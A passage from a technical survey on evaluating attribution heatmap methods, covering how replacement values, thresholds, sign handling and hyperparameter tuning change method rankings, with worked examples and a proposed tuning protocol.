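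| Learned mask, not smooth | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The five maps rank in the same order whether the starting image is blurred or grey. Switching from insertion to deletion moves the two learned masks from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and neither then beats a random map.

### A replacement image for each network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information, which they measure by how far the logits fall, and to keep the image close to the training data. The usual replacements improve on one of these goals at the expense of the other. Most of them also aren't neutral inputs. When the researchers gave the network an image made up entirely of the replacement, it often predicted some class with confidence.

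Filling the gap with a realistic reconstruction creates a different problem, because it can put back the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct map marks the snow and the test removes it, but the reconstruction fills the space with new snow. The classifier's score for "husky" doesn't fall, so the correct map gets a bad result.

An alternative to the standard options is an artificial image that produces no activation in the layer just before the output, so that only the output layer's biases remain. An optimizer starts from the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. For a given distance from the training data, this image removes more information than the standard options.

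The optimizer may not find the best replacement image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Each network needs its own image, so the deletion scores of two networks are no longer computed with the same replacement. The layer and the optimization procedure also have to be chosen. A better balance between the two measures doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

### How well rankings agree

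Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, measured how much rankings change with the value used to replace pixels. They ranked nine attribution methods and three uninformative maps: random values, an edge filter and a blob in the middle of the image. They ran six faithfulness metrics on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, using black, white and two kinds of random replacement.

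The study compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For pixel flipping and one other metric, τ between two replacement values was sometimes below 0.2. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so at τ = 0.2 the two rankings order about 26 pairs differently. Selectivity was the only metric for which τ always stayed above 0.85. It is similar to pixel flipping but removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so larger units may make a test less sensitive to the replacement value, although the study didn't test this separately.

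Pixel flipping and Selectivity also ranked the random map well on the ResNet-50, and no faithfulness metric consistently put all three uninformative maps at the bottom. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) had already found such metrics unreliable for the model it tested. It recommends analysing the mean-replacement and random-replacement versions of a metric as separate metrics.

In medical images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* found that the replacement value can determine whether the test can distinguish good maps from random ones. The study used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans and 116 test samples. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine the activations of a layer with their gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

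| Map | Black | Darkest value in the image | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

The black used here was far darker than anything in the test scans. The network's confidence fell whichever patches were blacked out, so the gap between the best map and the random one was only 0.009. Attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's calculation without painting over it, widens that gap to 0.176. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two methods in every column. Their order changes, but the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals.

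Wickstrøm and colleagues looked at what someone could do with this freedom on purpose. On MNIST digits, these are the deletion-style scores of three methods, where lower is better:

| Replacement | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blur | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

Both replacements are common in the literature, so a paper could report either row without raising suspicion. The researchers then searched 18 combinations of step size, replacement and normalization for ones that favoured a chosen method. On a dataset of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, with only 100 images, the gradient won whichever method they tried to favour.

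### Patches, steps and read-out

Removing single pixels favours maps whose highest-ranked pixels are scattered. Wang and Wang masked pixels of ImageNet photographs and found that random masking initially lowered a VGG-16's score faster than masking in Grad-CAM's order. The gradient, the deconvnet and Guided Backprop did best. All three pick out isolated pixels, as random masking does, whereas Grad-CAM marks connected areas.

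To separate the effect of choosing the right area from the effect of scattering the masked pixels, Wang and Wang masked a random selection of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score faster than either random masking or masking in Grad-CAM's own order, so both effects help. Scattered masking disturbs the network whatever it covers. A test that removes whole patches takes away most of the advantage of scattering, but it also makes small details harder to score, so large patches may favour coarse maps.

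The read-out can change the winner too. Suppose an image has two features, a and b, both equal to 1. The logit for "cat" is 5a + 3b = 8 and the logit for "dog" is 5a + 1 = 6. Removing one feature gives:

| Removed | Cat logit | Dog logit | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3 | 1 | Cat |
| b | 5 | 6 | Dog |

The best map ranks a first if the test tracks the cat logit, but b first if it tracks accuracy. Removing a lowers both logits by 5, so it also leaves the probability of "cat" unchanged. Wang and Wang therefore recommend tracking the score rather than accuracy, because an attribution method explains one class without information about the competing classes. By the same reasoning, the test should use whichever output the method explained, the logit or the probability.

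When two methods' curves cross, their ranking can depend on how much of the curve is scored. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports a pixel-flipping test in which the curve for integrated gradients has by far the steepest initial fall and then levels off. Scoring only the first part of the curve would rank the method higher than scoring all of it. In the MRI study, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM tied over the full curve but scored 0.110 and 0.117 over the first 30% of the steps. The argument for stopping early is that the network is tested on less damaged images, but Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that a stopping rule is one more setting to manipulate.

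### Signs and rescaling

Whether a map should keep its signs depends on the replacement value. Suppose a linear model has two pixels, both at a brightness of 0.5, with weights of 2 for pixel A and −3 for pixel B. The signed gradient ranks A first, and the absolute gradient ranks B first.

| Replacement | Change in score from A | Change in score from B | Better ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black (0) | −1 | +1.5 | Signed |
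| White (1) | +1 | −1.5 | Absolute |

*A matter of attitude* (2023) found that, for image classifiers, maps that kept only positive gradients did better than the standard gradient map when the test painted pixels black, and maps of negative gradients did better when it painted them white. The code example in Hedström and colleagues' paper on Quantus runs pixel flipping with black replacement and absolute values. If the map is signed, these settings can remove some pixels early even though removing them raises the score.

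Dividing a map by its highest value doesn't affect deletion or insertion tests, because the pixels stay in the same order. Rescaling can change the results of localization tests that apply a threshold, which usually stretch each map to run from 0 to 1 first. Suppose three pixels have the attributions −4, 0 and 6. Stretching the signed values gives 0, 0.4 and 1, so at a threshold of 0.3 the pixel with no attribution counts as highlighted. Taking absolute values first gives 0.67, 0 and 1, so the pixel that counted against the class is highlighted instead. A single extreme pixel can also push the rest of the object below the threshold. If that pixel has an attribution of 100 and the rest of the object has 20, the rest ends up at about 0.2.

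Another preparation step determines whether a map can use information about the class. The MRI study averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, to compare Grad-CAM fairly with methods that ignore the class, such as Attention Rollout. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and it fell from joint first place to last among the methods without class information, ahead of only the random map.

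### The localization threshold

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, studied thresholds on photographs of skin lesions. The test used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise melanoma and 500 images from the HAM10000 dataset, with an outline of each lesion. For seven methods, Aksoy divided the area where the highlighted area and the lesion overlap by the total area they cover. The table shows five of the methods. XRAI scores whole regions instead of pixels. The last column is the area under the curve of this ratio against threshold, from 0.05 to 0.95.

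| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME rises from fourth place at a threshold of 0.3 to second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. This reversal is real, but Aksoy exaggerates it in the paper's headline figure, writing that the threshold alone can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points. That figure compares two kinds of score for plain integrated gradients, whose threshold-free score is 33% below its overlap at 0.3 and 203% above its overlap at 0.7. The method ranks last at all three thresholds.

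LIME's overlap must have been the same at every threshold, because its threshold-free score is exactly 0.9 times its overlap, and 0.9 is the width of the range of thresholds. This suggests that the software had already turned the LIME map into a binary mask. Aksoy instead attributes the constant overlap to LIME's use of superpixels, but superpixels normally have different coefficients, and a higher threshold would drop the weaker ones. If the map was already a mask, LIME's lead at 0.7 comes from comparing it with six maps that were not.

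The threshold-free score avoids the choice of a single threshold, but it still depends on the range of thresholds and on how the maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It also gives equal weight to every threshold in that range, including ones nobody would use. The results depend on which lesions are in the dataset, too. Grad-CAM ranked sixth of the seven methods on small lesions and third on large ones, while a blurred version of integrated gradients went from second to sixth.

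### Using several replacement values

Stassin and colleagues recommend running faithfulness tests with more than one replacement value, and some recent papers do. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean colour and blur. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chooses mean colour in advance as its main replacement, then repeats the test with blur on the same maps.

Averaging results across removal methods can hide a disagreement between them. In the linear example, suppose we sum the scores after each removal, so that a lower total is better. Gradient times input gets 3 and the gradient gets 10 when removal sets features to zero, but they get 21 and 19 when removal lowers features by 1. Gradient times input wins on average, with 12 against 14.5, because setting x₁ to zero changes the score so much. Averaging the ranks instead gives a tie. Reporting the two results separately, as *MambaLIFT*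 does, lets the reader see that they disagree.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging each method's rank over every combination of settings that a researcher might reasonably use, which makes it harder to pick a convenient combination. This takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable. On ImageNet, the gradient had the best score at the standard settings and at all three manipulated ones, but the worst average rank. It must have done badly at many of the remaining settings, even though the search for settings that favour its rivals found none where it lost.

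### Combining removal orders

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that, with a fixed replacement value, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first can produce almost unrelated rankings of methods. The paper's remedy, ROAD, fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the two rankings agree much better. Guided Backprop did badly in both orders, although it was among the best in Wang and Wang's test and in Binder and colleagues' test with blurred patches. Averages of neighbouring pixels still keep some information about the removed pixels, which is why Picard and colleagues object to any replacement that depends on the image.

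*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) combines the two orders into one score by subtracting the area under the curve when the most relevant features are removed first from the area when the least relevant are removed first. Removing the least relevant features first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so the score equals insertion minus deletion when both use the same replacement.

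In the linear example, the combined score still ranks the two methods differently depending on the replacement. After one step with zero as the replacement, gradient times input gets 10 − 3 = 7 and the gradient gets −7. If removal instead lowers features by 1, they get −2 and 2. Picard and colleagues found the same problem on the ResNet-50, where the combined ranking of twelve methods still changed across ten replacement values. They think the ranking looked stable in the original study because none of the replacements there removed much information.

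### Comparing a map with its inverse

A deletion score is hard to interpret on its own. On some images, the network's confidence may drop sharply whichever pixels are removed first, so even a poor map gets a good score. The usual solution is to subtract the score of a random map, but a single random map is a noisy reference.

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, instead subtract the score of the inverse map, which has the same attributions with their ranking reversed, so (5, 1, 3) becomes (1, 5, 3). A result near zero means the map's order is about as good as an average one. On a small dataset with ten features, they could test all 3,628,800 possible orders. The new score ranked 85% of pairs of maps the same way as the original metric, and matching this took more than six random maps.

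The benefit varies with the metric and its settings. For pixel flipping on ImageNet, Kendall's τ improved over one random map by 0.11 to 0.15 with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 with single pixels. Faithfulness Correlation, whose results vary from run to run, showed almost no improvement. For pixel flipping, reversing the map is the same as reversing the removal order, so this repair also doesn't settle which replacement value to use.

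In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) use computer-generated birds to avoid having to choose a replacement value for removed parts. They remove a beak or a wing by rendering the same scene without it, so the network receives a complete image with no patch or blur. This works only for images that a computer can render part by part.

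## Should every method be tuned before it is compared?

Before comparing attribution methods, a researcher has to choose between three policies: run every method at its default setting, tune every method first, or report the scores for a whole range of settings. The policies can produce different winners. Suppose someone runs methods A and B at five settings each and gets these scores, where higher is better:

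| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default setting | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Best setting | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Worst setting | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Average of all five | 0.50 | 0.56 |

B wins at the defaults and A wins after tuning. B also wins on average, and its worst score is higher than A's default.

### What each policy measures

Default settings show what people get if they install a library and change nothing. Many papers use one fixed setting per method that isn't quite the default. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), for example, runs LIME with a kernel width of 0.25, which is the LIME package's default for images, and 1,500 samples, which is not the default. Other researchers can repeat a comparison like this because the settings are listed, but it doesn't show what a typical user gets or how well LIME can perform.

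Equal tuning shows how well each method does after the same effort to find a good setting. This is the right policy for claims that one method is better than another, because a poor setting can make a good method look bad. Similarly, *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* found that a puzzling drop in the accuracy of TRAK, which traces predictions back to training examples, came from too little tuning of one setting. But a tuned ranking is useful only to people who can tune the methods too. Someone who cannot score explanations on their own data may end up with A at 0.30.

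The range of scores shows what such a person risks. This range depends on which settings the researcher includes, since one absurd value can ruin a method's worst score. It also tends to widen as the researcher tries more settings, so every method should be tested with the same number of settings.

These policies are compatible. Tuning produces a score for every setting tried, so a researcher who includes the default can report all three results.

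### A search over 2,592 LRP settings

Tuning requires a definition of "best", and for LRP the best setting depends on the metric. Pahde and colleagues showed this with a search over γ, which controls how strongly LRP favours positive contributions. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network with batch normalization, and divided its layers into four groups: convolutions 1–3, convolutions 4–7, convolutions 8–10 and the fully connected layers. Each group could have a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. They tried each one with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 configurations. (One figure caption numbers the convolutions up to 13, but VGG-13 has only ten.)

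They scored the maps for faithfulness, localization, complexity, robustness to small changes in the image, and randomization, which here means how much the map changes when the user asks about another class. Different layers mattered for different metrics. Robustness depended mainly on γ in the lowest convolutions, and the other groups had no effect on it. Randomization depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers. This fits the fact that α1β0, the limit of the γ-rule for large γ, gives similar maps for different classes.

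For faithfulness, the best γ in the lowest layers also depended heavily on canonization. A researcher who tunes γ on the original network and then merges its batch normalization layers may therefore have to tune again.

A different combination scored best on each metric, so the search found no single best LRP. But a high γ in the lowest layers gave less noisy maps and better scores for faithfulness, localization and complexity. A user could reasonably adopt that setting without deciding which metric matters most.

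The published curves show the average score for each γ in one group over all the values in the other groups, and such averages can hide the best combination. Suppose there are only two groups, each with a low or a high γ:

| | Second group low | Second group high | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group low | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First group high | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A high γ in the first group looks better on average, but the best combination has a low γ in both groups. Pahde and colleagues avoided this problem in their example heatmaps by choosing the best and worst full combinations for each metric.

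Their results for ready-made LRP settings show the same conflict between metrics. These are the scores for VGG-16 after canonization:

| Metric | Excitation Backprop | α2β1 | ε+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Localization by rank (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Localization by mass (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
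| Sensitivity to small image changes (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Similarity to another class's map (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Every column is best or tied for best in at least two rows. Even the two localization metrics give conflicting results. Localization by rank takes as many top-scoring pixels as the object contains and measures how much of the object they cover, while localization by mass measures the share of total relevance that falls inside the object. A map with a few very strong pixels on the object and many weak ones elsewhere can score well by mass and badly by rank. A paper that reports "tuned LRP" therefore has to name the metric used for tuning.

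### Two hundred trials for some methods and none for others

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tuned more thoroughly than most. They introduced PatternLocal, which corrects the coefficients of a local linear model such as LIME's, and compared it with eight other methods. Most of the test images were synthetic, with small block shapes on a noisy background. The shapes determined the class, so the researchers had a mask of the correct pixels for every image.

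They used Bayesian optimization, which picks each new setting to try based on earlier results. Each search ran 200 trials on validation images, and they computed the final scores on separate test images. They tuned for the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match the mask. They repeated the search for every type of image and noise level, and each search took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores.

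| Method | Settings tuned |
| --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | LIME's kernel width, plus its own kernel width, kernel shape and regularization |
| LIME | Kernel width |
| Integrated gradients | Number of steps, integration rule |
| GradientSHAP | Number of samples, noise level |
| Gradient, Guided Backprop, DeepLIFT | None |
| Sobel and Laplace edge filters | None |

Giving two methods the same number of trials does not tune them equally if one of them has no important setting to vary. Integrated gradients got 200 trials, but both of its tuned settings affect only numerical error. The search left out the reference point, which can change the map completely. The plain gradient got no trials, though the researchers could have used SmoothGrad instead and tuned its noise level. Tuning PatternLocal, by contrast, could change the region it described and how strongly it corrected the coefficients.

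PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the harder synthetic images. But on images with smooth background noise and randomly placed and rotated shapes, the two edge filters did about as well or better, even though they do not use the model. The shapes have sharp outlines, which edge filters detect well.

On brain scans with artificial lesions, the ranking of the methods depended on a test setting. The table shows five of the nine methods, and lower is better in every column. The last two columns count only attributions above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

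| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside the lesions, above 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.976 |

PatternLocal moves from eighth of nine to first when the test counts only the strongest attributions, using a threshold of 0.9. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that this is more realistic because people look mainly at the most important regions. Their argument is fair, but other thresholds are possible. At 0.9, PatternLocal ranks sixth by the share of attribution that falls outside the lesions, although the scores of integrated gradients vary greatly between images.

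The masks also mark something different from what most attribution methods measure. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and another contains only the noise, x₂ = d. A model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (1, −1), which correctly shows that the model uses both pixels. The mask marks only x₁, because x₂ alone reveals nothing about the class, and PatternLocal is designed to give x₂ a score of zero. A zero score helps someone looking for the lesion, but it would mislead someone checking whether the model depends on the background.

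The study therefore supports the claim that tuned PatternLocal matches these synthetic masks better than LIME with a tuned kernel width. It is weaker evidence that PatternLocal beats the gradient methods, which it hardly tuned. It also doesn't show what users would get on ordinary data, where they have no masks to tune with.

### Searching over methods and settings together

Some tools choose the attribution method as well as its settings. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that match social media posts to claims fact-checkers have already reviewed. It searches over 11 methods and their settings, using 512 matched pairs in which people had marked the words that explained the match. The score is the average of faithfulness and plausibility, where plausibility measures agreement with the marked words.

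| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.819 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.797 |
| Gradient | 0.966 | 0.621 | 0.794 |
| LIME | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.781 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.927 | 0.354 | 0.641 |

Across all 11 methods, faithfulness varies by only 0.04 and plausibility by 0.32, so plausibility largely determines the ranking despite the equal weights. This is risky when the purpose is to find faults in a model. In the horse example, people would mark the horse, so a map that correctly showed the network relying on the copyright tag would get a low plausibility score, and the search would reject the method that made it.

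The winner also changed with the search procedure. When the tool combined faithfulness and plausibility into one score, an exhaustive search of 35 configurations selected the gradient, with an overall score of 0.784. When it treated them as separate goals, an exhaustive search of the same size selected occlusion, with a faithfulness of 0.957 and a plausibility of 0.646. Occlusion's two scores average about 0.80, which is above 0.784, so the first search should also have selected occlusion if both searches used the same data and configurations and the combined score weighted the two goals equally.

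Kriš and colleagues recommend a faster search with 14 trials. In the run with a single score, four of the 14 were duplicates, which left ten distinct configurations, too few to try each of the 11 methods. The options were also narrow. LIME, for example, could use only 80 or 90 samples. Kriš and colleagues describe no separate test set for the winning configuration. The tool can help someone find a reasonable configuration for one task, but its results don't show that occlusion is generally better than LIME.

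### Why the best of many scores is too high

A score measured on a limited number of images depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest score favours lucky settings. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations of that noise above the true value.

| Settings tried | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
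| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, the mean of 100 images has a standard error of 0.02. The best of ten equally good settings will appear about 0.03 better than it is. That is about twice the 0.014 gap between RISE and LIME in Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test on ResNet-50. With 1,600 images, this overestimate falls to about 0.008.

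These figures are a rough upper limit, because researchers usually score all settings on the same images. An unusually easy set of images raises every score equally, so it doesn't help any one setting win. Only noise in the differences between settings inflates the best score.

The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of images and measure it on another, so that luck on the first set doesn't inflate the final score. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* describes a comparison that tuned every method this way, with a grid search on 100 validation examples and a final test on 100 others. One version of the paper's own method had 9 possible settings and another had 133. The version with 133 did slightly worse on the test examples, with an average insertion score of 0.747 against 0.771, so having more settings to try doesn't guarantee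 a better result when the test data are separate. However, the validation examples came from the classifier's training data, and a classifier may respond differently to examples it was trained on.

Unequal tuning budgets are unfair even when methods are tuned and tested on separate data, because a longer search also finds settings that really are better. If the true quality of a method's settings varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten settings is on average 0.077 above the mean, and the best of two is only 0.028 above it. Two methods with the same mean and spread of quality would then differ by about 0.05 on average because ten settings were tried for one and two for the other.

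### Optimizing the explanation for the metric

Tuning changes a few settings to raise a score. One can go further and search for the explanation with the highest score, without using an attribution method. Zhou and Shah (2022) did this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

Their target combined two faithfulness metrics. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the model's output as words are deleted, most important first. Sufficiency is the average shortfall from the original output as words are added to an empty text in the same order. If f(x) is the original output, D the average output during deletion and I the average output during insertion, then comprehensiveness is f(x) − D and sufficiency is f(x) − I. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is therefore I − D, the insertion-minus-deletion score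 that some image studies use.

The score depends only on the order of the words, but 19 words, the average length of a review in the dataset, have about 10¹⁷ possible orders. Zhou and Shah therefore used beam search:

1. Try each word as the most important one and compute its part of the score.
2. Keep the best 100 partial rankings.
3. Extend each of these with every remaining word, and again keep the best 100.
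4. Repeat until every word has a place, then return the ranking with the highest score.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
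| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search was also slightly faster than LIME, at 4.4 seconds against 4.8. When it kept only one partial ranking at each step, it took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME. Zhou and Shah argue that anyone who accepts these metrics as measures of quality has no reason to prefer LIME or SHAP.

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Beam search might exploit the network's odd reactions to half-deleted sentences, which have little to do with how it reads the whole review. To test this, they scored the results on four other metrics. Beam search came first on one, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes, with 25.2% against LIME's 28.1%. On two others it was close behind LIME or clearly below it, and they rejected the fourth because a random order scored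 highest. They also shuffled the rankings, and beam search kept its lead on the target metrics even after considerable shuffling.

This answers only part of the objection, since the other metrics also remove words and measure how the output changes. Zhou and Shah ran a more independent test with planted clues. They gave the reviews random labels, added or replaced words to reveal the label, and retrained the network so that it had to use those clues. The table shows the share of clue words that each method placed at the top of its ranking.

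| Planted clue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| A sentence, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| A sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Beam search clearly leads only when the clue appears in one class. Deleting the clue then turns the review into an example of the other class, which earns a high comprehensiveness score. In the other tests, beam search is no better than LIME. Optimizing for the metric doesn't ruin the explanations, but most of the advantage on the metric disappears when the test has a known answer.

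Zhou and Shah point out that a classifier can't search its way to perfect accuracy because it has no access to the test labels. An attribution method, however, has access to the model and the input, which are all that faithfulness metrics use. A test is much harder to exploit if it uses information hidden from the method, such as where the clues are. *XAI-Units* (Lee and Wong, 2025) provides such tests, using models whose internal mechanisms are known, including features that interact or cancel out. However, a method may do well on small constructed models and still fail on a large trained network.

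Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) take an approach between ordinary tuning and a full search in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. They compute several attribution maps for a prediction and take a weighted average, choosing the weights to improve a metric for that prediction. Averaging helps when the maps' errors are in opposite directions. If the target value under a metric is 5 and two maps give 3 and 7, each has a squared error of 4, but their average has no error.

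The gain depended on the metric Decker and colleagues chose. On VGG16, weights chosen for robustness lowered the average sensitivity to small image changes to 0.424, compared with 0.515 for Guided Backprop, the best single method. Weights chosen for faithfulness gave a sensitivity of 0.644, worse than the 0.596 from a plain average. They also proved that weights estimated from m random samples of the metric come close to the best possible weights, with an error bound that shrinks as 1/√m. The bound limits sampling error but doesn't establish that the metric is a good one.

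Hyper-parameter tuning is a much milder form of the same thing. Someone who picks one of 20 noise levels for a whole dataset has little room to exploit the metric. Choosing a separate setting for each image gives far more room and brings tuning closer to beam search.

### Do automatic scores predict what helps people?

One could avoid these problems by testing whether explanations help people. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

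| Information added to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These averages include photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the network. On ImageNet, the differences between the heatmaps were not statistically significant, and a map that ignored the classifier did about as well as the two real attribution methods. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar training images did significantly worse than those who saw neither. Among machine-learning experts, those with similar images judged 77% of the labels correctly and those with Grad-CAM 68%, though the groups had only six and five people.

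Nguyen and colleagues compared each heatmap's localization score with how often people judged that image correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the three localization metrics gave correlations of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. All the other correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Few people saw each combination of image and explanation, so the accuracy for a single image was noisy, which lowers any correlation. The study shows that localization is a poor guide to which heatmaps help with this task. But it covered only two attribution methods and no faithfulness metrics, so it can't show whether a method with better faithfulness scores would help more.

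Zhou and Shah cite further studies from 2021 and 2022 that cast doubt on whether explanations help people detect spurious correlations, audit fairness or make decisions. They argue that researchers should show that explanations help people measurably more than having no explanation. In 2025, Kriš and colleagues still used agreement with marked words as a sign that non-experts would understand an explanation, without testing it on users. Tuning a method to an automatic score can therefore improve the score without making the explanation more useful.

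### A protocol for equal tuning

For a comparison meant to show which method is better on a given model and dataset, a workable procedure would be:

1. Decide what the explanation is for, and use that to fix the target score, the reference point and the treatment of signs. Don't choose these by search, because they change the question. If several choices are reasonable, run a separate comparison for each.
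2. Raise the number of samples, noisy copies or integration steps until the scores stop changing. These settings control numerical error and don't belong in the search.
3. For each method, list the remaining settings and their ranges before seeing any results. Include the library default and the recommended setting.
4. Give every method the same limit, such as 20 settings. If a method has only four sensible settings, try all four.
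5. Set aside two groups of images that the model did not train on, for example 500 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.
6. Choose one tuning metric in advance. Pick the best setting of each method for the whole tuning set, never for each image.
7. Run the chosen settings and the defaults once on the test images. Use the tuning metric and at least one metric of a different kind, preferably one with a known answer.
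8. Test an uninformative reference map in the same way. If it does as well as the tuned methods, the metric can't rank them.

Tuning methods over the same number of settings can still take very different amounts of computation. Testing 20 settings on 500 images requires 10,000 maps per method. A gradient method with one backward pass per map needs 10,000 passes, while LIME with 1,000 samples per map needs 10 million model evaluations. If that is too much, the researcher can try fewer settings for every method or use fewer tuning images.

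Tuning has to be repeated for each new model or dataset. For example, γ settings tuned for VGG-13 may not suit a transformer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, found no attribution method that was best under all the conditions tested.

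## What must a comparison report so that others can repeat it?

Someone can repeat a comparison of attribution methods by rerunning the original code, writing new code from the paper's description, or testing whether the ranking holds for other models or data. These roughly match reproducibility, replicability and generalizability, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) lists as separate goals. A paper may make one kind of repetition easy and another impossible, depending on what it leaves out.

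### What each kind of repetition needs

To rerun the code, others need the scripts, model weights, images, random seeds and software versions. If any of these is missing, they may get different numbers without being able to tell why. *Delta-Audit* (2025) includes a list of package versions and seeds, and a digital fingerprint of each figure for detecting changes. The researchers behind *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) archived the explanations themselves and linked every figure to the script that produced it. When they couldn't reproduce a number from an earlier draft, they corrected the draft.

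Rerunning a comparison's code repeats any mistakes in it, but new code written from a clear description might reveal them. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated photographs. The detector saw only the central square of each photograph, but their early scoring code stretched the heatmap over the whole picture. After they fixed this, the overlap score of one of their own methods rose from 0.398 to 0.489, which moved it from clearly below two maps that ignore the detector to about level with the better one.

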